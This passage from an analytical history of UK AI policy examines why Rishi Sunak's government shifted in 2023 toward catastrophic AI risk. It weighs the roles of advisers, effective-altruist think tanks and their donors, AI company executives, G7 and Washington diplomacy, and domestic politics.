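Another possibility is that Dunn's date is too early. He seems to have put Hinton's conversation with Burghart several months too early, and a similar error here would mean de Zoete arrived in the spring. De Zoete's full title, adviser to the prime minister and deputy prime minister, also suggests a later date. Oliver Dowden, already a Cabinet Office minister, became deputy prime minister on 21 April 2023. He had a more obvious use for an AI adviser than his predecessor, Dominic Raab, who ran the justice department.

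The date of the White House visit could settle the matter, but nobody has given one. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went there publicly in May 2023. If de Zoete was talking about that visit, the London briefing may have been the meeting of 24 May or part of the preparation for it, and it could not have caused a change that had already begun. But an earlier, private warning is plausible. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, so the company had something to warn governments about well before the public saw the model. Dunn also tells the story of the briefing before that of Altman's meeting with Sunak, which officials recorded in February 2023.

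Dunn does not name his source for the conversation with Case. It may have been Case himself, who spoke to Dunn on the record about a different meeting. The lists of outside meetings that senior officials declare would be the first place to look for the two companies' names.

If the briefing took place by February, de Zoete has a stronger claim than Hogarth or Hinton to have brought the danger to Downing Street's attention. He worked there, he reached the head of the civil service, and Sunak later made the companies' argument himself. Even so, the effect would have been slow, because the white paper ruled out specific action on large language models for the time being. Either the briefing had not yet persuaded anybody with the power to change the text, or it had come too late in the drafting.

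### The people Cummings recruited

Some people in Downing Street had been trying to interest the government in AI for years. Cummings arrived there in July 2019 wearing a T-shirt with the logo of OpenAI, which few people in British politics had heard of. In January 2020 he advertised for "weirdos and misfits", and James Phillips, a neuroscientist, was one of the first scientists to answer. Cummings also wanted a data science team that could inform ministers without going through the departments. Laura Gilbert, who had used computers to study particle physics and detect heart disease, became its head.

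Phillips told Dunn that he had expected to find "deep competence" behind the political circus. Instead the experts were outnumbered, and often nobody in the discussion was familiar with the technology. When he met a group of MPs in 2021 to warn them that AI models could reflect somebody else's politics, one of them asked him, "What's AI?"

The story shows how little attention AI got before ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence that Parliament ignored a warning about catastrophe. Phillips was worried about foreign or corporate influence over the models' output. That is closer to Hogarth's and Clifford's concern about countries that use AI built elsewhere without building their own than to a concern about extinction. His listeners that day were MPs, who could not have set up a taskforce even if they had understood him.

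Cummings left No 10 in November 2020, almost two years before Sunak moved in, so he held no official position during the shift. His influence may have lasted through people such as de Zoete, who joined the Cabinet Office board in 2020, although de Zoete's biography does not say who proposed him. Cummings could also have advised Sunak privately, but we would need a dated message or a firsthand account from either man to know what he said about AI and whether it made a difference.

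Patrick Vallance had a more regular route to the prime minister. He was the government's chief scientific adviser until spring 2023, and telling ministers about new technology was part of the job. His best-known comment on AI that spring was about jobs. He next appears in Dunn's account in November 2024, when, as Keir Starmer's science minister, he introduced Hassabis to a cabinet that wanted to hear how AI could save money and speed up public services. These episodes show that he expected AI to have large effects on the economy, but not what he told Sunak in private about the gravest risks.

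### Why the warnings carried in 2023

ChatGPT was the biggest change between the MPs' question in 2021 and Sunak's speech two years later. Once ministers could ask a chatbot a question and get a fluent answer, nobody had to explain to them what AI was. Dunn argues that Sunak, who had spent time in Silicon Valley, also understood the technology better than most people in Westminster. An adviser warning him about AI's abilities could therefore assume much more knowledge than Phillips could.

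The people giving the warning had changed as well. In 2021 it was Phillips, a scientist Cummings had hired, describing what AI might one day do. By 2023 the companies selling AI were telling governments that they did not fully understand their own models. A sceptical official could easily dismiss Phillips as an enthusiast, but would have found it harder to explain why OpenAI would invent a defect in its own product.

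Confusion in Whitehall probably helped too. After ChatGPT appeared, the new science department, its Office for AI, the Government Digital Service and several other bodies competed for money, staff and control of the subject. Someone in No 10 at the time called the contest "tense". None had clear authority over AI, and many of the science department's staff worked for months without an office or an email address. That left room for a few advisers with the prime minister's backing. The taskforce's direct line to him spared Clifford and later Hogarth some of the arguments that had worn down Cummings's recruits.

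ChatGPT, a prime minister who liked technology and a disorganised Whitehall were all in place by March 2023, yet the white paper gave existential risk only a few words, so something more had to happen between then and the middle of May. In the week before 24 April the cabinet discussed AI. According to the April announcement, ministers agreed on its "transformative potential" and on the need for regulation that keeps people safe without preventing innovation. On 24 April Sunak announced the taskforce's funding, the government made Clifford's advisory role public, and DeepMind met the prime minister to discuss the risks of frontier AI. If the advisers did change Sunak's mind, they most likely did so in those weeks, and the notes they wrote for him then would be better evidence than any of the interviews they have given since.

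## Long-termist think tanks and their funders

Clifford and de Zoete came to AI through business. Before they took an interest in it, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had spent years developing the argument that AI might destroy humanity, with money from a few wealthy donors. In September 2023 Politico argued in an investigation that effective altruists had helped to change Sunak's position, and critics of the government soon built on its account. The movement had people and money in Britain before the spring, but Politico's best examples of it reaching the government come from the summer.

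### The four research bodies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Oxford Martin School, part of the university, helped to pay for it until 2015, according to the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that people might be unable to control a machine much cleverer than themselves. The institute produced more philosophy than policy, and Oxford closed it in 2024.

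Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2020) told supporters that its staff studied biological catastrophes and extreme environmental risks as well as AI. It openly wanted to influence governments, and it hoped to bring together policymakers and others. Rees could also raise these risks in the House of Lords.

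The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It began as a programme inside Bostrom's institute and became independent in 2021.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was the closest of the four to a conventional think tank. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther set it up in London in 2019 as Alpenglow. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, lists its services to government as policy advice, workshops, recommendations for managing extreme risks, and help with "expert placements into government". Even this organisation worked on unethical uses of AI and its effects on the economy and society, as well as the risk of extinction.

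### Who paid for them

The two most important funders were Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, sometimes alongside the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes how six people estimated the good each additional sum would do at each applicant, discussed their estimates and revised them. Tallinn and McCaleb then decided how far to defer to each of the six. The method favours projects that at least one adviser is enthusiastic about, even if the others are not. A grant therefore shows that somebody Tallinn trusted thought highly of an organisation, not that Tallinn told it what to advise ministers.

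These are the main sums that the funders have published.

| Body | Donor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Tallinn | $2.81 million | 2021–22 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Open Philanthropy | £4 million, plus up to £3 million in matching funds | Probably from October 2024 |
| GovAI | Tallinn and McCaleb | $608,000 | 2021 |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | About $3.06 million | 2020 to early 2023 |
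| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | About $9.94 million | May 2023 to February 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $250,000 | 2019–21 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | At least $17.4 million | 2017–21 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Tallinn, McCaleb and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $743,000 | 2020–21 |

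Tallinn gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience three grants, the last of which was $908,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). Together they made up roughly two-thirds of the money listed in the EA Forum profile, so one donor funded most of a think tank that advised the British government. The profile also lists more than £1 million from a private foundation interested in poorer countries and socially responsible investment, $100,000 from another foundation, and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund. Some of that last sum may also have been Tallinn's, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a $699,000 grant from him to the same infrastructure fund. Donors in this field often pay into one another's funds, which makes the number of independent backers look larger than it is.

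The effective altruism movement's links with these bodies were administrative as well as financial. Tallinn's grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and his $591,000 for GovAI, went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central charity. Small organisations often use a larger charity to receive donations, so this doesn't mean the charity controlled them, but it does connect both to the movement.

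The Oxford and Cambridge institutes had a wider range of backers, though Open Philanthropy became by far the largest funder of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) lists awards of up to £13.4 million, partly for the programme that became GovAI. At Cambridge, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is outside the movement, supported a project on extreme technological risk. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, later gave $1 million, some of which paid for a new director who started in July 2023.

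Much of this money came after Sunak's shift, so the grants can make the donors' part in it look larger than it was. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists a 2023 grant of $3 million, and another of its pages dates that support to May, the month Sunak changed his tone. But the grant stood at $1.5 million in March 2024 and reached $3 million only after an update in July 2024. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in August 2023. The £4 million grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* seems to have come more than a year later. After the summit, donors could see that work on British policy had prospects, and they probably gave money for that reason.

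### What the government heard before May 2023

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, at GovAI and released it before peer review. They have a stake in the debate, but their history is still useful because it shows how often the government and Parliament encountered the idea of an AI catastrophe and did little about it.

In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered machines that "far surpass our own cognitive abilities" and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". The following year Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but his speech led to no policy.

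The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had more success in 2021. That June it published *Future Proof*, which Mercer and Dannreuther wrote with Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute. They wanted the government to follow progress in AI more closely and to recruit more people with technical knowledge. Three months later ministers published the National AI Strategy. Most of it was about growth, and its regulatory sections were about bias, transparency and jobs. But as Ritchie and colleagues point out, a section near the end proposed future work on potentially catastrophic dangers. The think tank may have helped to get that section included, but so may Cummings's recruits and officials who had read Bostrom.

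The government then moved the other way. In July 2022 it published the policy paper on which the white paper was based, and asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Tallinn had made his third grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience weeks or months earlier, which suggests that money and advice were not enough to move British policy.

The white paper of March 2023 partly reversed this. It included a sentence on existential risks from AGI and suggested that developers might have to report very large models. Both ideas were familiar to researchers at GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They are probably the best sign that the think tanks' arguments had reached the science department, though nobody has shown who suggested either. But a sentence in a white paper is a small result for several years of work, and the white paper was part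 of the position Sunak moved away from.

Some people from this research community also worked in government. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote GovAI's history, had been a senior policy specialist in the Cabinet Office on a temporary secondment. In April 2023 Nitarshan Rajkumar, a machine-learning researcher from Cambridge, became an adviser in the science department. He arrived after the white paper and before Sunak's remarks about guardrails, so he could have helped to shape the safety passages in the taskforce announcement of 24 April or the statement of 24 May.

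Rajkumar's appointment does not establish that think tanks turned Sunak towards catastrophic risk. He worked for the department, whereas the shift centred on No 10, and there is no evidence that a think tank placed him in the department. Ministers had just decided to spend £100 million on foundation models and needed somebody who understood the technology. In 2023 many young researchers in the field worried about safety, whether or not they called themselves effective altruists.

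Tallinn's money reached Parliament more directly in 2021, when he gave $171,000 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in long-term problems. Such groups can hold meetings and publish reports, and they help make a subject respectable, but they have no power over the prime minister's policy.

### Politico's evidence in order of date

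Politico described a movement with rich donors and like-minded researchers that had helped turn the government from pursuing growth to fearing an AI catastrophe. Its evidence of contact between the movement and the government is good, but the three strongest items date from July, August and September, after Sunak's turn in the spring.

Anderljung and more than twenty others wrote the July paper, "Frontier AI Regulation", which researchers presented at No 10 that month. "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed rules for the most capable models, those that might have abilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping somebody carry out a cyber-attack or a biological attack. Regulators would have to deal with the models themselves, which the government had declined to do in its white paper, as well as their uses.

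Training the most powerful models took enormous amounts of computing power, and the amount was growing about fourfold each year, so only a handful of companies could afford it. Supporters argued that a government could therefore regulate those few and leave everyone else alone. Critics replied that such rules would concentrate power in the companies that could comply with them, and that the dangers to national security were speculative.

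The paper's authors included Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two others, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, had received $253,000 from Tallinn in 2021 for work with GovAI. So the paper shows think tanks, donors and AI companies working together on a proposal and taking it to Downing Street. But by then Sunak had already announced the summit and the companies' promise of access, and Hogarth was in his job.

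The word "frontier" in the taskforce's new name in September is weaker evidence of the paper's influence than it seems. Sunak was already calling the three companies "the frontier labs" on 12 June, four American developers founded a Frontier Model Forum in July, and by the end of the summer everybody involved was using the word.

The plan to second Whittlestone to the government came in August. Her think tank openly offered such placements, and this one would have put an employee of a body that lobbied on AI policy among the people writing that policy. Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at the Cambridge centre, objected to placing think-tank staff in government. His objection carries some weight because he shared the centre's worry about extinction and had no reason to want ministers to ignore it.

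A secondee usually goes back to the employer that pays her, and that employer has to satisfy its donors. She may give honest advice and still think about the problem as her colleagues do. But Whitehall was very short of people who understood these models, and the other experts mostly worked for the companies that made them. Universities and firms also lend staff to departments. The arrangement is easier to defend if ministers publish who is paying a secondee and keep her away from decisions that affect her employer, but those who lose the argument will still feel that their opponents were working inside government.

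By September, the taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 from Tallinn to the center, given a few months before Sunak's shift. The taskforce needed people who could test models for severe risks, and almost nobody except the movement's donors had paid anyone to learn how. The choice of partners shows that the network influenced how Britain carried out its new policy, but it does not explain why Britain adopted it.

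Politico's earlier evidence is about connections, such as Clifford's speech at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference. The speech shows that Clifford and the movement were on good terms, but conference organisers invite outsiders whose support they want, and a government adviser who speaks to AI researchers may be trying to recruit them. Clifford's March interview with Sifted, which was mostly about economic strength, is better evidence of what he was telling the government that spring.

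### Ties between the movement and the companies

Some critics thought the think tanks and the AI companies were one lobby. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report from the campaign group The Citizens in the weeks before the summit, drew attention to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and to the funder's disclosure of personal relationships with people there. At the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy's head was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

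The same report records that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and again in 2022. Hassabis therefore had money in the company before Clifford began designing a unit that would deal with DeepMind. This was a conflict of interest, but it was unrelated to effective altruism. The campaigners present it alongside the movement's grants, which makes the two look like parts of the same scheme.

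Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) appeared on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, and warned that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce. It presented an investigation by The Citizens, who had listed the Politico article among their references. The two later pieces therefore partly depended on the Politico article and did not confirm its conclusion independently. Byline Times was also writing about the taskforce's members, most of whom joined after June.

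The donors and the companies also wanted different things. Tallinn supported the Future of Life Institute, giving it $347,000 in the second half of 2020 alone, and the institute later aimed its pause letter at companies like Anthropic. A donor who invests in an AI company and also funds a campaign to halt its work is either hedging or sincerely worried, and he makes a poor agent for the industry. Still, the ties meant that the movement's researchers and the companies' executives knew one another well, used the same terms and could easily reach each other. When Altman, Hassabis and Amodei spoke to Sunak about existential threats, they were using ideas that Bostrom's institute had helped to develop, whether or not any think tank was involved in the meeting.

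### The replies to Politico

The government disputed that effective altruists had this influence, and said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core. That is probably true, but somebody can take up a movement's ideas without joining it. Few people in British politics would have wanted to be called effective altruists in September 2023, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, was about to stand trial for fraud.

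Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, replied that the lobbying had stayed the same and events had changed. The previous five years mostly support him, since steady lobbying does not easily explain a sudden change in the government's position. The think tanks had made much the same case to governments that ignored it, mentioned it briefly or, in 2022, told regulators to focus elsewhere. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, Hinton resigned, and within eight weeks of the white paper the prime minister put his name to a statement about existential threats.

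Belfield's argument has two weaknesses besides his own interest in it. The lobbying was not quite steady, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was only four years old and most of its early money had arrived since 2021. More importantly, the same network was behind some of the events. The organisations behind the pause letter and the extinction statement had both received money from the movement's donors, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then running Belfield's own centre, signed the pause letter. Campaigners who organise a statement and get hundreds of famous people to sign it help create the events that the government responds to, and Belfield's argument leaves out his own side's part in this.

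But the network did not release ChatGPT, and the extinction statement depended on the support of the three chief executives, which a grant to a think tank could not have bought. The statement also came after Sunak's tone had first changed. Belfield's account fits the weeks before 19 May better than Politico's, which fits the period from June onwards, when the government needed plans and staff and the movement had both ready.

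Ritchie and colleagues give much the same account as Belfield. They credit ChatGPT with "galvanising concerns", then describe the two open letters and the meeting with the chief executives, and they give GovAI no role in that spring's decisions. GovAI depends on donors who care about influence, so it had a reason to claim some credit, and the omission counts a little against Politico's account. But it also had a reason to be discreet, because newspapers had accused its friends of capturing British policy two years earlier.

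### Advice from outside the network

Sunak was also getting similar advice from outside this network, which suggests that the shift did not depend on it. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, published on 13 June 2023, recommended having the taskforce report directly to the prime minister, dissolving the government's existing AI Council, and introducing regulation that "goes well beyond existing proposals" while still attracting talent and firms. The institute belongs to a former Labour prime minister and is mainly interested in technology as a way to improve government and the economy. Hogarth's direct line to Sunak became public five days after the paper, though ministers had probably settled this before it was published.

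The Blair institute's report came out the day after the London Tech Week speech, so it cannot have caused the shift, and by then the institute could see which way Sunak was going. The report does show that people could support a stronger taskforce and tighter regulation for the sake of British competitiveness, without first accepting that AI might end humanity. Onward, a think tank close to the Conservative Party, would be a better comparison in one respect, because Sunak's ministers had more reason to listen to it. If Onward proposed making AI safety a British speciality before 19 May, that would be strong evidence against the view that only effective altruists could have suggested this to ministers.

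Earlier, in a Commons debate on data protection, the Conservative MP Damian Collins said that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the white paper "toothless exhortation" and said it would completely fail to regulate the development of AI. Neither argument relied on the prospect of extinction. Collins did mention the pause letter, however, so the network had given him an occasion to speak, even if the argument was his own.

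The idea of a summit had also been raised outside the network. In 2018 the Lords committee that thought superintelligence a distraction proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Two accounts differ on who revived the idea, but neither attributes it to a think tank. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on Politico's later reporting, say that the three chief executives argued in May 2023 for a summit led by Britain, whereas TIME's sources remembered Sunak inviting them to one.

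These other bodies did not supply the emphasis on extreme risk. Britain could have held a summit on jobs, bias or the power of a few American companies, as many campaigners wanted. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, argues for attention to such issues in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the only focus, and it complains that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley. The sums that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn gave to four British institutions make the complaint about resources plausible.

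Those resources gave the movement an advantage once No 10 had decided to act. Officials who wanted to know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or which models a law might cover, could ask people whom Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had been paying to work on such questions. Someone who wanted a summit on labour rights would also have found plenty of experts, but few with a programme of tests that a new government unit could start running by the autumn.

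## Diplomacy and domestic politics

Donors could pay for researchers, but Sunak still needed a reason to spend his own time on catastrophic AI risk. On one view, the subject was politically useful to him whatever he privately thought of the danger. Britain wanted an international role after leaving the European Union, his party was losing support, and in May 2023 no other head of government had made the gravest risks of AI a personal cause.

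### The flight to Hiroshima

Sunak made his "guardrails" remarks before the G7 summit opened on 19 May, so they could not have resulted from the leaders' discussion there. Bloomberg had already published them by then, and The National wrote that he spoke while travelling to the summit. One report in The Guardian placed the remarks on the flight home, which must be wrong.

The summit may still have prompted the remarks. AI was on the agenda, so officials would have prepared something for him to say. City A.M.'s *How Rishi Sunak is trying to strike a balance on AI regulation* called his choice of the G7 no coincidence, because politicians use such meetings to send messages to both foreign leaders and voters. Reporters also had a domestic reason to ask about AI, since BT had just announced up to 55,000 job cuts, partly because of the technology.

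On the way to Japan, Sunak reportedly talked about jobs, disinformation and the need for rules to keep up with AI. Neither Bloomberg nor The National quoted him on catastrophe. Preparing for a summit could easily explain a more cautious tone about regulation, but not the mention of "existential threats" in the UK government statement of 24 May.

The G7's conclusions do not explain Sunak's turn towards catastrophic AI risk, because they focused on other concerns. In their communiqué of 20 May, the leaders of the G7 (2023) wrote that international governance of new digital technologies had "not necessarily kept pace". They discussed AI alongside quantum computing and the metaverse, and wanted its governance to reflect shared values such as fairness, transparency, safety and privacy. They also told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or music, and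 named it the "Hiroshima AI process", as eNCA's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* reported. The group would cover subjects ranging from copyright to disinformation, according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023).

### A watchdog, a laboratory or a panel

At the end of May, government sources told The Guardian that a new international agency for AI was unrealistic. On 3 June The Times reported that Downing Street was considering one. NDTV's *Rishi Sunak considers global AI watchdog to oversee threats* relayed that it would be a global authority based in London and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which promotes nuclear safety standards and checks that countries are not using nuclear energy for weapons.

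*Rishi Sunak wants to launch a global AI watchdog* noted that Sam Altman had been promoting that model and had met Sunak the week before. This is one of the clearer signs of a company's idea reaching No 10, although the comparison with nuclear weapons was so common by then that officials could have thought of the model themselves.

A second proposal was for a laboratory modelled on CERN. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who had advised an American AI company, thought that both models fitted Sunak's plans and that a version of CERN could provide a "very controlled environment" for development, according to Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*, which drew on the Financial Times. Hogarth had made a similar argument in April, but others had also suggested a CERN for AI, so the idea cannot be traced to him. Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*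 presented the watchdog, the laboratory and a summit as a "grand plan" that Sunak was taking to Washington.

A laboratory modelled on CERN would have carried out research that governments had agreed to share. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would have needed the right to examine what companies were building. Most of the leading companies were American, so the inspectorate could have done little without the US government's consent.

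Only the proposal for a summit survived the visit, and Sunak and Biden did not mention an agency at their press conference. In London on 12 June, Sunak spoke of making Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, which Alliance News took as a bid to house a global regulator. By October he was proposing a milder option, an expert panel modelled on the one that reviews climate science for governments. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023) lists what Sunak obtained at Bletchley, including an advisory panel and a report on the state of the science, which Yoshua Bengio would chair with a British secretariat.

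Between June and November the proposed body lost its inspection powers, while Britain kept a central place in the arrangements. This is consistent either with the government wanting a leading role for Britain more than it wanted a regulator, or with Sunak wanting a strong agency and other countries refusing.

A report from the same month makes the first reading somewhat more likely. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting a binding treaty on AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the United States was reportedly trying, with British and Canadian support, to weaken the treaty so that it would cover a country's companies only if that country chose to include them. The treaty was about human rights rather than catastrophe, so Sunak could consistently have resisted it while fearing catastrophic AI risk. But his government does not seem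 to have been seeking binding international rules.

### Washington

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day before he met Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the previous week's extinction statement. Countries, companies and researchers would meet in the autumn to agree ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks.

Much of the rest was about business. Officials said the British AI sector was worth £3.7 billion and employed 50,000 people, and claimed that leaving the EU let Britain act "more quickly and agilely". They announced that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI. They also included supportive quotations from Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and executives at Microsoft, Palantir and Faculty. At least some of these firms must have known about the summit before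 the public did.

Biden gave Sunak the endorsement he wanted, telling reporters that the people who built AI were "very concerned about it getting out of hand" and that he was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall" (Biden, 2023, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*). Sunak himself linked AI to Brexit. He acknowledged that people had wondered what kind of partner Britain would be outside the EU, asked them to "judge us by our actions", and gave AI as an example of a technology the country was now free to regulate faster.

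Sunak had other reasons to welcome a success that day. Chris Mason of the BBC asked him whether the economic agreement he had just signed was an admission that he had failed to get the full trade deal his party had aimed for at the last election. Sarah Smith wrote in an analysis for BBC News (2023), headed "Biden said what Sunak wanted to hear", that a close relationship with America mattered more than ever to a "conviction Brexiteer" like Sunak. A summit on AI safety let Biden praise British leadership without making any concession on trade.

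Sunak also took care not to sound too pessimistic about AI. Asked about the extinction statement, he began with AI's benefits and recommended an essay that "one of your leading venture capitalists" had just published. He was probably referring to Marc Andreessen, whose "Why AI Will Save the World" appeared that week and dismissed the fear that AI would kill everyone. Andreessen's firm had met Sunak in April. If so, Sunak praised an essay that rejected the idea of extinction risk while using warnings about that risk to justify his summit.

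### What Sunak stood to gain

The EU had been working on its AI Act, a broad law regulating the technology, since 2021. Sanchez Graells, a legal scholar, expected it to give the EU a first-mover advantage in setting a global standard. Britain had no vote on the law, although its companies would have to comply to sell AI in Europe. At its own summit, Britain could choose the subject and the guests. Sanchez Graells thought its bid to lead on global AI regulation could be seen as "a calculated move to boost the country's tech sector". He doubted that other countries would let Britain control global regulation, partly because Japan had offered a similar set of principles in 2019.

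Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more impressed by what Sunak managed. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the summit "something of a coup" and wrote that few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have bet on the world letting Britain take the lead.

The Conservatives were far behind Labour in the polls, had lost more than 1,000 council seats on 4 May, and had to face a general election by January 2025. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) reported a view that Sunak's interest in AI regulation was "image-building" for a deeply unpopular leader. But Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* for the Institute for Government, thought the summit "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner" and took that as a reason to believe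 Sunak when he said the subject mattered.

Securing a legacy is a more convincing motive for Sunak than winning votes. Gill suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have seen leading the response to AI as his best chance of being remembered, and as a distraction from problems at home. In June 2023 he had more time than that, but he already had good reason to expect defeat.

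Some commentators suspected that Sunak was also thinking of a job in Silicon Valley. He had an MBA from Stanford, and after the Bletchley summit he interviewed Elon Musk on stage in London in a manner Gill found "oddly deferential". They were half right. *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he was still in Parliament, representing a rural constituency, but was also advising Goldman Sachs, Microsoft and Anthropic. His ties to California better explain why he followed AI closely and found its executives credible than why he raised the risk of extinction. A politician looking only for work there could have praised the technology without mentioning that risk.

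### Pressure from MPs

Sunak also faced demands for action from MPs in both main parties. Lucy Powell, Labour's digital spokeswoman, told The Guardian in early June that developers of advanced AI should need a licence, as makers of medicines and operators of nuclear plants do. Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons business committee, wrote to the prime minister suggesting that Britain host an international body similar to CERN. David Davis, a Conservative MP and former cabinet minister, was pressing for tougher regulation.

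Most of this came after the prime minister's tone had changed, and MPs who wanted new legislation did not get it. Jones's suggestion resembled what Downing Street was considering a few days later, but Altman and Hogarth had put forward similar ideas, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the AI Act through the European Parliament, said in an article carried by ITPro Today that Britain had been "asleep at the wheel, from the Parliament all the way to the executive" before the pause letter in March.

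Labour's position may have influenced Sunak more by exposing him to criticism than by persuading him. If Labour accused him of doing too little about a danger that was getting heavy news coverage, he could point to a summit, which did not require a bill. No one who worked for him has said that he reasoned this way.

### Sunak's own account

In spring 2026, Sunak appeared on *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft president Brad Smith. He recalled thinking about AI during his time in California and being "keen to make sure that the UK was positioning itself well" when he took office in autumn 2022. By his account, he was interested in national advantage first and became worried later, at "a particular moment that led to the summit", the visit by Hassabis, Amodei and Altman.

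By Sunak's account, the three men came to Downing Street to tell him that the technology was improving so fast that it surprised even them, and that it would bring new risks that political leaders would have to deal with during their time in office. He thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this". He said that world leaders needed a meeting devoted to AI, and that the companies should attend because private firms were building the technology.

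Sunak's account contradicts TIME's version of the same evening, in which he surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself and invited them to a summit before they left. It also differs from the report, which Ritchie and colleagues repeat, that the executives argued for a British summit. All three accounts treat the meeting as important but differ on who deserves the credit. Sunak's is the only one from a named source, and it is more believable on that point because he gave up credit he could have claimed under the other accounts.

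The dates Sunak remembers fit the record fairly well. An order to his staff on 25 May would have left thirteen days before the announcement, and newspapers were reporting the plan in the week after the meeting. He remembers wanting to organise the event in six months, which roughly fits the summit's opening on 1 November. His account of the June visit to Washington is less reliable. He recalls Biden saying then that the US administration would send the vice president, but Gill noted that Kamala Harris confirmed her attendance only on 26 October.

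More importantly, Sunak did not mention the remarks on the way to Japan, the April meeting with DeepMind at which officials recorded a discussion of risk, or anything his own advisers had told him. People often remember one striking evening and forget the weeks that prepared them for it. He was also telling the story to the president of one company that pays him, about the head of another, and it flatters everyone involved: responsible executives warn a prime minister, and he listens. His account is good evidence of why he called a summit, but weaker evidence of when he began to worry.

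He also remembers resistance inside government, where officials were nervous about holding the first global summit on the subject at such short notice. If that is accurate, Sunak had to insist on the summit and did not get it from the civil service as a ready-made plan for restoring British influence.

### Why he chose extreme risk

The political explanation explains the form and timing of Sunak's actions well. The G7 and the Washington visit were already scheduled, he needed something to announce, and the white paper had set the aim in March of Britain leading the international conversation. But Brexit and the Conservatives' unpopularity don't explain why extreme risk became the theme in late May, because Britain had left the EU more than three years earlier and the party had been unpopular for much of the time since.

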